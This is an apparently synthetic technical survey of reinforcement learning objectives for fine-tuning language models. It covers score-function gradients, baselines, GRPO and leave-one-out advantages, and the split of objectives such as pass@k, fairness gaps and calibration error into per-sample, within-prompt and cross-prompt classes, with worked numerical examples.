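# Per-sample, within-prompt and cross-prompt objectives for language-model outputs

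## How training on one reward per response works

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model produced. The model generates an answer, something outside the model gives it a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. In the standard form, each answer gets its own reward and the goal is a high average reward.

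Training on one reward per response covers a lot of what developers want, but not all of it. Some requirements apply to several answers jointly, such as variety, or that at least one of ten attempts solve the problem. Others, such as equal error rates for two groups of users, involve answers to many different questions. Objectives for language-model outputs therefore fall into three classes. A per-sample objective averages a score that each response receives independently of the others. A within-prompt objective depends on the whole distribution of responses to a prompt. In a cross-prompt objective, the value of a change at one prompt depends on what the model does at others. The per-sample class is the simplest, and most methods for the other two are adapted from it.

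### Prompts, policies and rewards

A prompt x is the text a model receives. A response y is everything the model generates in return, including any working before the final answer. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, which makes it a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Its parameters are written θ.

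The *reward* r(x, y) is the number a response receives. It can come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or from a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples of such programs. Often the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) treat an entire response as one action. Classical reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of actions, and each token could count as an action, but they argued that this is unnecessary for language models because the reward arrives only when the response is complete. Treating the response as one action makes each prompt a single decision, which keeps the mathematics short.

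The standard objective is the average reward over prompts and responses:

```
J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ],   x drawn from the training prompts D,  y drawn from π(·|x)

     = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y)
```

In the second line, r is a fixed table with one entry for every prompt and response, and the policy supplies only the weights on those entries. J is therefore a *linear objective*. If training moves 0.01 of probability from a response with reward 0 to one with reward 1, the average reward at that prompt rises by 0.01, regardless of the policy's other probabilities at that prompt or at any other.

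### The score-function gradient

To raise J, an optimiser needs its gradient with respect to θ, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. Nobody can compute the sum over y, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. Nor can anyone differentiate through a unit test. A short derivation gets around both problems:

```
∇J = E_x Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y|x)
   = E_x Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)
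   = E_x,y [ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]
```

The first line differentiates only the policy because r does not contain θ. (A reward that varied with the policy would add a second term.) The second line uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the third rewrites the sum over responses as an average over samples from the policy. One can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by ∇log π(y|x), and averaging the results. The vector ∇log π(y|x) is called the *score*, and it points in the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of y fastest. A response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so every token's score is multiplied by the same reward.

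The method goes back to Williams (1992), who named it REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and worked with small networks of random units. Williams assumed that the reward depends only on the most recent input and output, with one limited exception for tasks where a single reward arrives at the end of an episode of several steps. A language model that generates a response token by token is in roughly this situation.

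Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that training on one reward per response is close to ordinary supervised training. Both move along ∇log π(y|x), but supervised training takes y from a dataset, while here the model generates y and the reward weights the step. They conclude that if a model never produces a correct answer to a question, there are no correct answers to that question to train on, and no refinement of the algorithm changes that.

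### Bias, variance and baselines

A gradient estimate from a finite sample is random, and it can be wrong in two ways. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over all possible samples and the true gradient. Its *variance* measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. Averaging many independent estimates reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. The REINFORCE estimate has no bias, but its variance can be large.

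Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 10 and 11. With one sample per step, the update makes the sampled response more probable, whichever it is, and the increase is only slightly larger for the better one. Williams showed that when rewards are always positive, as here, learning becomes a biased random walk that can settle on the worse output. Subtracting 10.5 from every reward fixes this, because every update then makes the better response more probable.

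This subtraction is harmless on average because the expected score is zero:

```
E_y[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0
```

The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one, so the score averages to zero over responses sampled from the model. Multiplying the score by a number b keeps that average at zero, provided b does not depend on the response whose score it multiplies. We can therefore subtract b from the reward without changing the average gradient. The number b is called a *baseline*, and it may depend on the prompt, on earlier training steps, or on other responses. The difference r(x, y) − b is called the *advantage*.

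The proof also requires that y come from the current policy, which is not always true in real systems. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, caution that the baseline term does not generally average to zero when a different policy generated the responses. This mismatch occurs when a system generates responses before earlier updates have finished, or uses one batch for several updates.

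A good baseline is close to the policy's average reward at the prompt, which for 0/1 rewards is the success rate p(x). Williams noted that the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is a different quantity and is harder to estimate. But *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the average reward as the optimal baseline by assuming that the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward at each prompt.

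The average reward is unknown and has to be estimated. PPO, for years the usual algorithm, does this by training a second network called a critic, which is often as large as the policy. A critic reduces variance, but its errors can introduce bias. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this tradeoff by varying how far PPO relied on the critic's predictions rather than on the reward received. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the setting with the least bias and the most variance reached the highest reward, and results worsened steadily as reliance on the critic grew. They argue that variance is a smaller problem here than for a network starting from random parameters, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. The experiments concern preference tuning with a learned reward, but current practice in mathematics and coding has also largely dropped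 the critic.

### The sampling loop

What replaced the critic is more sampling. One training step now typically goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of B prompts.
2. Sample G responses to each prompt from the current policy. These G responses form a *rollout group*.
3. Score every response.
4. Turn the rewards in each group into advantages.
5. Multiply each response's score by its advantage, average over all B × G responses, and move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

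In code, step 5 is a loss function equal to minus the advantage times the log-probability of the response, averaged over the batch. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) states that the software must treat the advantages as constants and differentiate only the log-probabilities.

The number of prompts per batch and responses per prompt varies a good deal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses 32 prompts with 16 responses each, for 512 rollouts per step. *CoTrace* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, samples eight responses per prompt in its main recipe.

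For step 4 there are two common rules. The *leave-one-out* rule compares each response with the average of the others in its group:

```
A_i = r_i − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)
```

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

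The other rule comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with 64 responses per question. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, an operation known as *centring*, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
```

Centring on its own breaks the independence rule, because the group mean includes r_i. The centred reward equals the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, so the average update has the same direction but is slightly shorter. The result is therefore both biased, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) say in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, and equivalent up to a change of learning rate, as Zhou and colleagues say.

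In a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response has a leave-one-out advantage of 1, because the other three rewards average 0. Each wrong response has an advantage of −1/3, because the other three rewards average 1/3. The group's mean reward is 1/4. Its standard deviation is 0.433 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by four, and 0.5 if it is divided by three.

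| Rule | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −0.33 |
| Centring only | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, standard deviation 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With the raw reward, the three wrong responses contribute nothing to the update. Every other rule lowers the probability of each wrong response, with a third of the weight it puts on raising that of the correct one. For this group, these other rules differ only by an overall factor. That factor matters when training on many prompts, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates from prompts where nearly all responses earned the same reward. Davis and Recht show that this changes the objective itself. The set-up in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* omits this division.

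If all four responses had failed, or all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the group would add nothing to the update. At a success rate of 1/4, this happens to about 32% of groups of four. *CoTrace* drops such groups and samples more prompts to refill the batch. Since the dropped groups would have added nothing, refilling makes the average step longer but doesn't change its direction.

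Full GRPO also reweights responses by the ratio of new to old probabilities, because a slightly older policy generated them. It also penalizes drift from a reference model.

### What more samples buy

Gong and colleagues give an exact formula for the error of the leave-one-out estimate, meaning its expected squared distance from the true gradient:

```
error = c₁/B + c₂/(B·G) + c₃/(B·G·(G − 1))
```

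Here c₁ measures how much the gradient differs from prompt to prompt, c₂ is the sampling noise that remains even with a perfect baseline, and c₃ is the noise added by estimating the baseline from the group. The estimate is unbiased, so all of this error is variance, and it goes to zero as the number of prompts grows. With a fixed number of prompts, larger groups shrink the last two terms toward zero but don't change c₁/B.

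With a fixed budget of B × G responses, a larger group means fewer prompts. The error is then smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Zhou and colleagues had argued that the best group size depends on the data and the model and not on how long training runs. The later paper, by an overlapping team, found it shifting between checkpoints of the same run, and so re-estimates it during training. Either way, this is a question about efficiency. Groups of four and groups of sixty-four estimate the same gradient of the same J. (GRPO's division spoils this a little: the standard deviation comes from the group, so the objective it implies varies somewhat with G.)

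### Why the other responses do not matter

All of this requires that the reward r(x, y) not depend on the other responses. A grader can therefore score responses in any order and on different machines, and the update is a plain average of their contributions. Within a rollout group, a wrong answer's advantage does change when other answers are right, but only through the baseline, which cancels on average. The other responses therefore affect the noise in the update but not the objective.

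One can check this by removing the group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) samples one response per prompt and uses a running estimate of that prompt's success rate as the baseline. The estimate comes from earlier steps, so it is independent of the new response. The method is partly meant to save time, since a group can't be used for training until its slowest response is finished. In the paper's simulation of agent tasks with very uneven durations, dropping groups raised throughput by a factor of 4.35. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way also beat its GRPO counterpart by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five hard mathematics benchmarks, when scored on the majority answer from 32 responses.

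The property fails when a reward depends on other samples. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) trains a model so that the features of its responses match those of reference text. A response gets a higher reward for resembling the reference text and a lower one for resembling the other responses in its group. The usual leave-one-out average is no longer a valid baseline, because the other responses' rewards depend on the response being evaluated. An independent baseline requires recomputing each of those rewards without that response.

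## Three classes of objective and how to tell them apart

One can picture a policy as a table of probabilities π(y|x), with a row for every prompt and an entry for every response. An objective turns the whole table into one number, and its class depends on how it does so:

```
linear:          J(π) = E_x Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y)

within-prompt:   J(π) = E_x [ F_x( π(·|x) ) ],   F_x non-linear

cross-prompt:    J(π) is not a sum of separate terms, one per prompt
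```

The linear formula is the standard average reward. In a within-prompt objective, F_x maps the whole row for prompt x to one number. An example is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, write it as E_x[1 − (1 − p(x))^k]. Each prompt contributes its own term, which is nonlinear in the success rate p(x) when k > 1. A cross-prompt objective can't be split into one term per prompt. Measuring how unequal the success rates are, for example, requires comparing prompts with each other.

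The reward in the linear formula has to be fixed, since otherwise pass@k would be linear too. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on scores given to sets of responses, includes this requirement in its definition. It excludes any set objective that equals the average of some reward g(x, y) that doesn't depend on the policy. A policy-dependent g always exists. For pass@2, g is 1 for a correct response and p(x), the probability that a second attempt succeeds, for a wrong one. The average of g is p + (1 − p)p = 1 − (1 − p)², which is pass@2, but g changes whenever the success rate does.

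Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, made a similar distinction between "pointwise" and "distributional" constraints. In their example, every text should be about sports and half of the texts should mention a female character. A reward for sports text is enough for the first constraint, because the average reward is highest when every text complies. But a reward for mentioning a female character pushes the share of texts that do so toward 100%, and a penalty pushes it toward 0%. A fixed reward can at best make every share equally good. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes the related point that only a group of samples can show whether a model matches a target distribution.

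Khalifa and colleagues worked with a single distribution of texts, so they needed only one non-linear class. With many prompts, a goal for "half" of the stories is ambiguous. It could mean half of the stories written for each prompt, which is a within-prompt goal, or half of all stories regardless of prompt, which is a cross-prompt goal.

General reinforcement learning has the same linear/non-linear distinction. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes standard reward as linear in how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and treats exploration, imitation and diversity as non-linear utilities. This non-linear class would include both within-prompt and cross-prompt objectives. Separating the two is useful in practice for language models because responses to x alone are enough to estimate F_x, while a cross-prompt objective also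 needs responses to other prompts.

### Two tests

The mixing test starts from two policies, A and B. For every response, flip a fair coin and sample from A or from B accordingly. The result is a third policy whose probabilities are the averages of theirs. A linear objective always satisfies

```
J(½A + ½B) = ½ J(A) + ½ J(B)
```

A linear objective has to satisfy this equation for every pair of policies, so a single violation shows that an objective is not linear, while a single pair that satisfies it proves little. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not produce the mixture, which requires a new coin flip for each response. With one flip for all k attempts, pass@k would also equal the average of the two scores, and the test would not detect that it is nonlinear.

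The separability test checks whether the gain in the objective from a given change to the response distribution at one prompt, x, depends on the policy at another prompt, x'. If it does, the objective is cross-prompt. If it never does, for any prompts and any changes, the objective is a sum over prompts, and the mixing test determines whether it is linear or within-prompt.

Another quick check for an objective defined on k samples is whether changing k changes the objective. Average reward is the same objective for any k, but Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that pass@k and majority voting become different objectives when k changes.

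### An example with two prompts

Suppose a model receives the same arithmetic question in English and in Portuguese, equally often, and can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. Policy A is usually right in English and usually wrong in Portuguese, and policy B is the reverse. An equal mixture of the two policies is right half the time in each language.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Mixture |
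|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in English | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Success rate in Portuguese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass@2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| English minus Portuguese | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Squared gap | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

Policy A and the mixture have the same average reward, so a linear objective based on correctness alone can't distinguish them, even though the mixture has a higher pass@2 and no gap between the languages. The table also serves as a mixing test. The mixture's average reward and signed gap equal the averages of A's and B's values, but its pass@2 and squared gap do not.

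In the separability test, if the English success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, average reward rises by 0.05 and pass@2 by 0.045, regardless of the Portuguese success rate. The change in the squared gap between the two languages does depend on the Portuguese rate. The squared gap rises by 0.09 if that rate is 0.1, but falls by 0.07 if it is 0.9.

Something similar happens in real training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares several training objectives that reached similar rewards on held-out prompts. Ordinary GRPO had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a benchmark for demographic discrimination. According to the paper, normalising rewards within a rollout group can't correct this because it cancels only reward shifts that all responses in the group share. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*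 (2025) instead puts male and female versions of a question in the same batch and trains the model to reduce differences in information content between the answers.

### Success rates and their variance

*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the boundary between within-prompt and cross-prompt objectives for the case where the policy matters only through its success rates. It defines a pointwise utility as an average E_x[g(p(x))] for some function g. The derivative with respect to the success rate at x is g'(p(x)), which one can compute from that prompt alone. In training, this derivative weights the prompt. It equals 1 for average reward, 1/p for the average of log p(x), and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for an idealised GRPO. GRPO is therefore outside the linear class, because dividing by the standard deviation makes its weight depend on p.

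Their contrasting example is the variance of success rates across prompts:

```
U = E_x[ p(x)² ] − ( E_x[ p(x) ] )²

derivative at x = 2 p(x) − 2 E_x[ p(x) ]
```

The second term of the derivative contains the average over all prompts, which Sun and colleagues call "a global coupling". With two equally frequent prompts, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their success rates. Under policy A, the derivative at the English prompt is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. If the Portuguese success rate rises to 0.9, the derivative at the English prompt drops to zero, even though the English success rate hasn't changed. CurveRL's own training method weights a prompt by where its success rate falls among those of recent batches.

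The within-prompt class is wider than the pointwise family. For example, Poly-EPO multiplies the average reward of a set of responses by a measure of how varied their strategies are, and this variety can differ between two policies with equal success rates.

### Gaps with and without a sign

The signed gap passes the mixing test because it is an average reward in disguise:

```
E[r | English] − E[r | Portuguese] = E_x,y[ c(x) r(x, y) ]

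c(x) =  1 / (share of English prompts)       if x is in English
c(x) = −1 / (share of Portuguese prompts)    if x is in Portuguese
```

The training set determines these shares, so c(x) r(x, y) is a fixed reward. In the example, a correct answer earns +2 in English and −2 in Portuguese. Maximising this reward would teach the model to give wrong answers in Portuguese. A fairness objective must instead favour gaps close to zero, which requires the square or absolute value of the gap, and both are cross-prompt.

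*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the signed form by treating demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, as pairs of constraints. In each pair, neither a signed difference nor its negative may be above zero. Each constraint is linear, and a classifier that picks at random among several others has the average of their errors and of their group rates. The method attaches a multiplier to each constraint that penalizes violations. With the multipliers held fixed, the problem becomes ordinary classification with a loss for each prediction. The non-linearity moves into the rule that updates the multipliers.

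This approach covers many definitions of fairness, but not calibration, because Agarwal and colleagues require the conditioning event to be independent of the classifier. Calibration concerns, for example, how often a model is right when it is 80% confident, and the model determines which cases those are.

### Different formulas, same ranking

The logarithm of the overall mean reward, log E_x[p(x)], fails both tests. Raising the English success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 0.154 when the Portuguese rate is 0.1, but by only 0.069 when the Portuguese rate is 0.9. An equal mixture of two policies with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 scores −0.69, while the average of the two policies' scores is −0.92. By its formula, this is therefore a cross-prompt objective.

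In practice, the logarithm of the mean reward is no harder to optimize than the mean itself. The logarithm is an increasing function, so both objectives rank policies the same way. Its gradient is the gradient of the mean divided by the mean, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. Averaging the logarithms instead gives E_x[log p(x)], a within-prompt objective that ranks policies differently. Under it, policy A scores −1.20 and the mixture −0.69, although their mean rewards are equal.

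A variant of the mixing test catches such cases. If two policies tie under a linear objective, their mixture ties with them, and any increasing function of that objective preserves the tie. So if two policies tie but their mixture scores differently, no fixed reward can reproduce the ranking. For example, policies A and B both score 0.59 on pass@2 but their mixture scores 0.75, so pass@2 is not an increasing function of average reward.

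The variant follows from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a preference between two options should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine the standard axioms with one of their own to work out which goals expected reward can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals.

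Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a related result for rankings of policies that depend on several expected rewards. A single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the expected rewards gives the same ranking. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a ranking of policies by their lowest expected reward, unless the same reward is always the lowest. In the example, the lower of the two success rates is 0.1 for both A and B but 0.5 for their mixture.

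Skalse and Abate compare whole rankings of policies, not just the best policies, because training in a complex environment often can't find the best policy. This matters for pass@k because, as Davis and Recht note, a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would maximise every increasing function of the success rate at once. With only one question, these functions also rank all policies identically. They disagree when raising the success rate on one question means lowering it on another.

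### Prompts that share parameters

Such trade-offs are common because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves the English answer may make the Portuguese one worse. Barakat and colleagues call this negative interference and detect it by a negative inner product between the gradients of two prompts' success rates.

Interference is a property of the network rather than the objective, and it also occurs under plain average reward, so it doesn't make an objective cross-prompt. The separability test changes one row of the probability table and keeps the others fixed, even if no gradient step could do that.

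Interference between prompts can still make two objectives conflict. For any single prompt, average reward and pass@2 give updates in the same direction. But the pass@2 gradient weights each prompt by 2(1 − p), which under policy A is 0.2 for English and 1.8 for Portuguese. If the prompts interfere strongly enough, this ninefold difference can make the combined pass@2 update conflict with the average-reward update. Barakat and colleagues prove that under such a conflict, a small enough step raises pass@k and lowers pass@1.

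### Extra outputs and auxiliary variables

Some non-linear objectives have linear counterparts in which the model outputs more in each response. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list K different answers in one response. For a question with one correct answer, the response earns 1 if the list contains it. Success within K attempts is here a property of a single response, so its average is linear.

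This goal differs slightly because the model chooses the K answers together instead of drawing them independently. Its accuracy on one selected answer was higher than that of a model trained to give single answers on a programming benchmark (49% versus 29%), but lower on medical diagnosis (42% versus 50%).

Whether a penalty on confidence is linear in the policy also depends on how the confidence is obtained. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence q with its answer, and subtracts from the reward the squared difference between q and the 0/1 correctness score. The expected penalty is smallest when q equals the probability that the answer is right. Because q is part of the response, the objective is linear. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead derives confidence from the model's distribution over answers with different meanings. A squared penalty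 on that confidence is not linear, because the confidence itself depends on the policy.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is cross-prompt even with stated confidences. It sorts responses from all prompts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Whether a wrong answer raises or lowers the calibration error therefore depends on the other answers in its bin.

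An auxiliary variable can have the same effect as an extra output. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a form with a threshold η:

```
CVaR_α = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E_y[ max(η − r(x, y), 0) ] }
```

For a fixed η, the expression in braces is the average of a fixed reward. Take 0/1 rewards and α = 0.2. Setting η = 1 gives 1 − 5(1 − p), setting η = 0 gives 0, and CVaR is the larger of the two. At a success rate of 0.9 the best threshold is 1 and CVaR is 0.5. At 0.5 the best threshold is 0, and so is CVaR. The threshold has to follow the policy, so Liu and colleagues train a second network to predict it. (Their reward also includes a KL penalty, which depends on the policy in its own right.)

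### Where common objectives belong

An objective that sums several terms is normally cross-prompt if any one of them is. For example, average reward minus a squared gap is cross-prompt because of the squared gap.

| Objective | Class | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Linear | Each response has a fixed reward |
| Correctness minus squared error of a stated confidence | Linear | The confidence is part of the response |
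| Success of one response that lists K answers | Linear | The whole list is one response |
| Signed difference between two group means | Linear | Each prompt has a fixed positive or negative weight |
| Pass@k with independent responses, k > 1 | Within-prompt | Curved in the success rate |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | Within-prompt | Depends on several responses jointly |
| Average of log p(x) | Within-prompt | Ranks policies as average reward does if there is only one prompt |
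| Average reward of a set times its diversity | Within-prompt | Needs more than the success rate |
| Match to a target distribution at each prompt | Within-prompt | A fixed reward favours extremes |
| CVaR at each prompt | Within-prompt | Linear once the threshold is fixed |
| Logarithm of the overall mean reward | Cross-prompt | Ranks policies as average reward does |
| Variance of success rates across prompts | Cross-prompt | The derivative contains the overall mean |
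| Squared or absolute gap between groups | Cross-prompt | Fixed multipliers make the constrained version linear |
| Lowest group mean | Cross-prompt | Linear only if the same group is always lowest |
| Match to a target share over all prompts | Cross-prompt | One prompt can compensate for another |
| Expected calibration error | Cross-prompt | Bins combine responses to different prompts |

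## Turning a smooth objective into a reward that depends on the policy

No fixed reward is equivalent to pass@k or to a squared gap between groups. But any smooth objective is nearly linear over a small enough training step, so its slope at the current policy can serve as the reward for that step. The step changes the slope, so the reward must be recomputed before the next one.

### The first variation

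Take a single prompt. Let p be the current distribution over its responses, F(p) the objective, and q any other distribution. Replacing a small share ε of p with q changes the objective by an amount nearly proportional to ε. The *first variation* of F at p is the function f that gives this rate of change for every q:

```
F((1 − ε)p + εq) = F(p) + ε ( E_q[f(y)] − E_p[f(y)] ) + an error that shrinks faster than ε
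```

*Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (Guevara, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to train generators of molecules. If q always produces the same response y, the rate is f(y) minus the average of f under p. When there are finitely many possible responses, f(y) is the partial derivative of F with respect to p(y). Adding a constant to every f(y) doesn't change the rate, because the constant cancels between the two averages.

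For average reward, f(y) is r(x, y) at every policy. For a non-linear objective, f changes as the policy does. With many prompts, each appearing with frequency D(x), the definition becomes

```
f(x, y) = (1 / D(x)) · ∂F/∂π(y|x)
```

In the within-prompt class, f(x, y) depends only on the response distribution at x, while in the cross-prompt class it also depends on the response distributions at other prompts. Policy A from the two-language example is right 90% of the time in English and 10% in Portuguese. Training it to shrink the squared gap between these success rates gives a correct English answer a reward of −3.2, a correct Portuguese answer +3.2, and any wrong answer 0. When the two rates are equal, every reward is 0, and if the Portuguese rate becomes higher, the signs swap.

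### The gradient identity

To train the model, we need the gradient of F with respect to the parameters θ. The chain rule and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π give it in three lines (for one prompt; averaging over prompts gives the general case):

```
∇F(π_θ) = Σ_y f(y) ∇π_θ(y)
        = Σ_y π_θ(y) f(y) ∇log π_θ(y)
        = E_y[ f(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ]
```

This is the score-function gradient with f in place of r. One gradient step on a smooth objective of any class is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning step with f as the reward. The software computes f at the current policy and treats it as a constant, as it does any advantage. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity for image generators in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. They point out that f is defined only up to an additive constant, which is the baseline in ordinary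 reinforcement learning.

Freezing f still gives the full gradient of F, even though f depends on the policy. The second term described earlier appears when the objective is *the average of* a policy-dependent reward. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) calls such a reward "parametric" and splits the gradient into one part that passes through the reward and one that passes through the policy. Here f is the first variation of F, and its average need not equal F. Because f is a derivative of F, it already accounts for both parts.

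A reward of 1 for a correct response and the success rate p for a wrong one averages to pass@2. Freezing this reward favours correct responses by 1 − p, half the true derivative of 2(1 − p). The first variation is 2 for a correct response and 2p for a wrong one, and the difference between them is the full derivative.

Keeping the second term is sometimes better. *REAL* (2026) trains language models to grade text, with a reward that depends on the model's parameters through the predicted score. The gradient has one term for exploring different reasoning before the score and a second that corrects the score directly by backpropagation, which is possible because the right score is known.

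### An example: the probability that two samples agree

Suppose a model gives one of two answers, with probabilities π = (0.8, 0.2). Two independent samples agree with probability

```
F(π) = π₁² + π₂² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68
```

A developer who wants more variety would minimise F. The first variation, 2π(y), is 1.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so the rewards are the negatives of these, −1.6 and −0.4. The average reward is −1.36, which makes the advantages −0.24 and +0.96. The update therefore moves probability toward the rarer answer.

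Suppose training continues with these rewards frozen. The second answer always earns 1.2 more than the first, so the average reward keeps rising until the model gives only the second answer. The true optimum is an even split, but training ends at the worst possible result, where two samples always agree.

| Probability moved to the second answer | New policy | Change in F predicted by the frozen reward | Actual change in F |
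|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.79, 0.21) | −0.012 | −0.0118 |
| 0.1 | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| 0.6 | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.72 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (0, 1) | −0.96 | +0.32 |

The prediction is off by 2m², where m is the probability moved. This error is negligible for a small step, but it exceeds the predicted gain once m is above 0.6. Recomputing the reward as the policy changes avoids the problem. At (0.7, 0.3) the rewards are −1.4 and −0.6. At an even split both are −1, so the average update is zero and training stops.

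### Objectives defined on k samples

The agreement probability belongs to a large family of objectives, which average a score s given to k independent responses jointly. Pass@k is another member, as is the product of reward and diversity in Poly-EPO. If the order of the responses doesn't matter, their first variation has a simple form. Written out, F is a sum over all possible sets of responses:

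```
F(p) = Σ p(y₁) p(y₂) ⋯ p(y_k) s(y₁, y₂, …, y_k)
```

Differentiating with respect to p(y) gives one term for each of the k positions that y can occupy. By symmetry these terms are equal, so

```
f(y) = k · E[ s(y, y₂, …, y_k) ],   y₂, …, y_k drawn from p
```

The reward for a response y is k times the expected score of a set of k samples that includes y. For the agreement probability, k is 2 and the expected score is the probability π(y) that the other sample is also y, so the reward is 2π(y).

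Orney and colleagues leave out the factor k. This only rescales the gradient, so a larger learning rate makes up for it. But if the objective has another term with its own weight, such as a KL penalty, leaving out k also changes the balance between the two terms.

Orney and colleagues subtract the mean score of all sets as a baseline. Guevara and colleagues subtract the expected score of the other k − 1 responses alone, which turns the reward into a marginal contribution, the amount that y adds to a set. Their score is *hypervolume*. If molecules are scored on two desirable properties, one that scores 3 and 1 covers a 3-by-1 rectangle, and the hypervolume of a set is the total area its rectangles cover. The molecules (3, 1) and (1, 3) together cover an area of 5. Adding (2, 2) contributes 1, while adding a second copy of (3, 1) contributes nothing.

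For each response in a rollout group, the estimate can use the average score of the sets that the response forms with other members of the group. If four samples are A, A, A and B, each A agrees with two of the other three, so its estimated first variation for the agreement probability is 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. B agrees with none, so its estimate is 0. The estimate is unbiased because, for any given response, the other samples are independent draws from the policy.

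### Convex objectives as a game

The identity applies to a single step. Whether many steps lead to the best policy depends on the shape of F. The best-understood case is *convex reinforcement learning*, which minimises a convex function, or maximises a concave one, of the agent's *occupancy measure*, meaning how often it takes each action in each situation. If a language model's whole response counts as one action, the occupancy measure is D(x)π(y|x), and the theory applies directly.

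Minimising agreement, maximising pass@k and shrinking a squared gap are all convex problems in this sense. *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) lists average reward minus variance, and the average over the best outcomes, among the objectives that do not give convex problems.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) showed that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can solve a convex problem if something else keeps changing the reward. They start from the fact that a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangents, which Fenchel duality expresses as

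```
F(p) = max over λ of { λ·p − F*(λ) },   where F*(λ) = max over v of { λ·v − F(v) }
```

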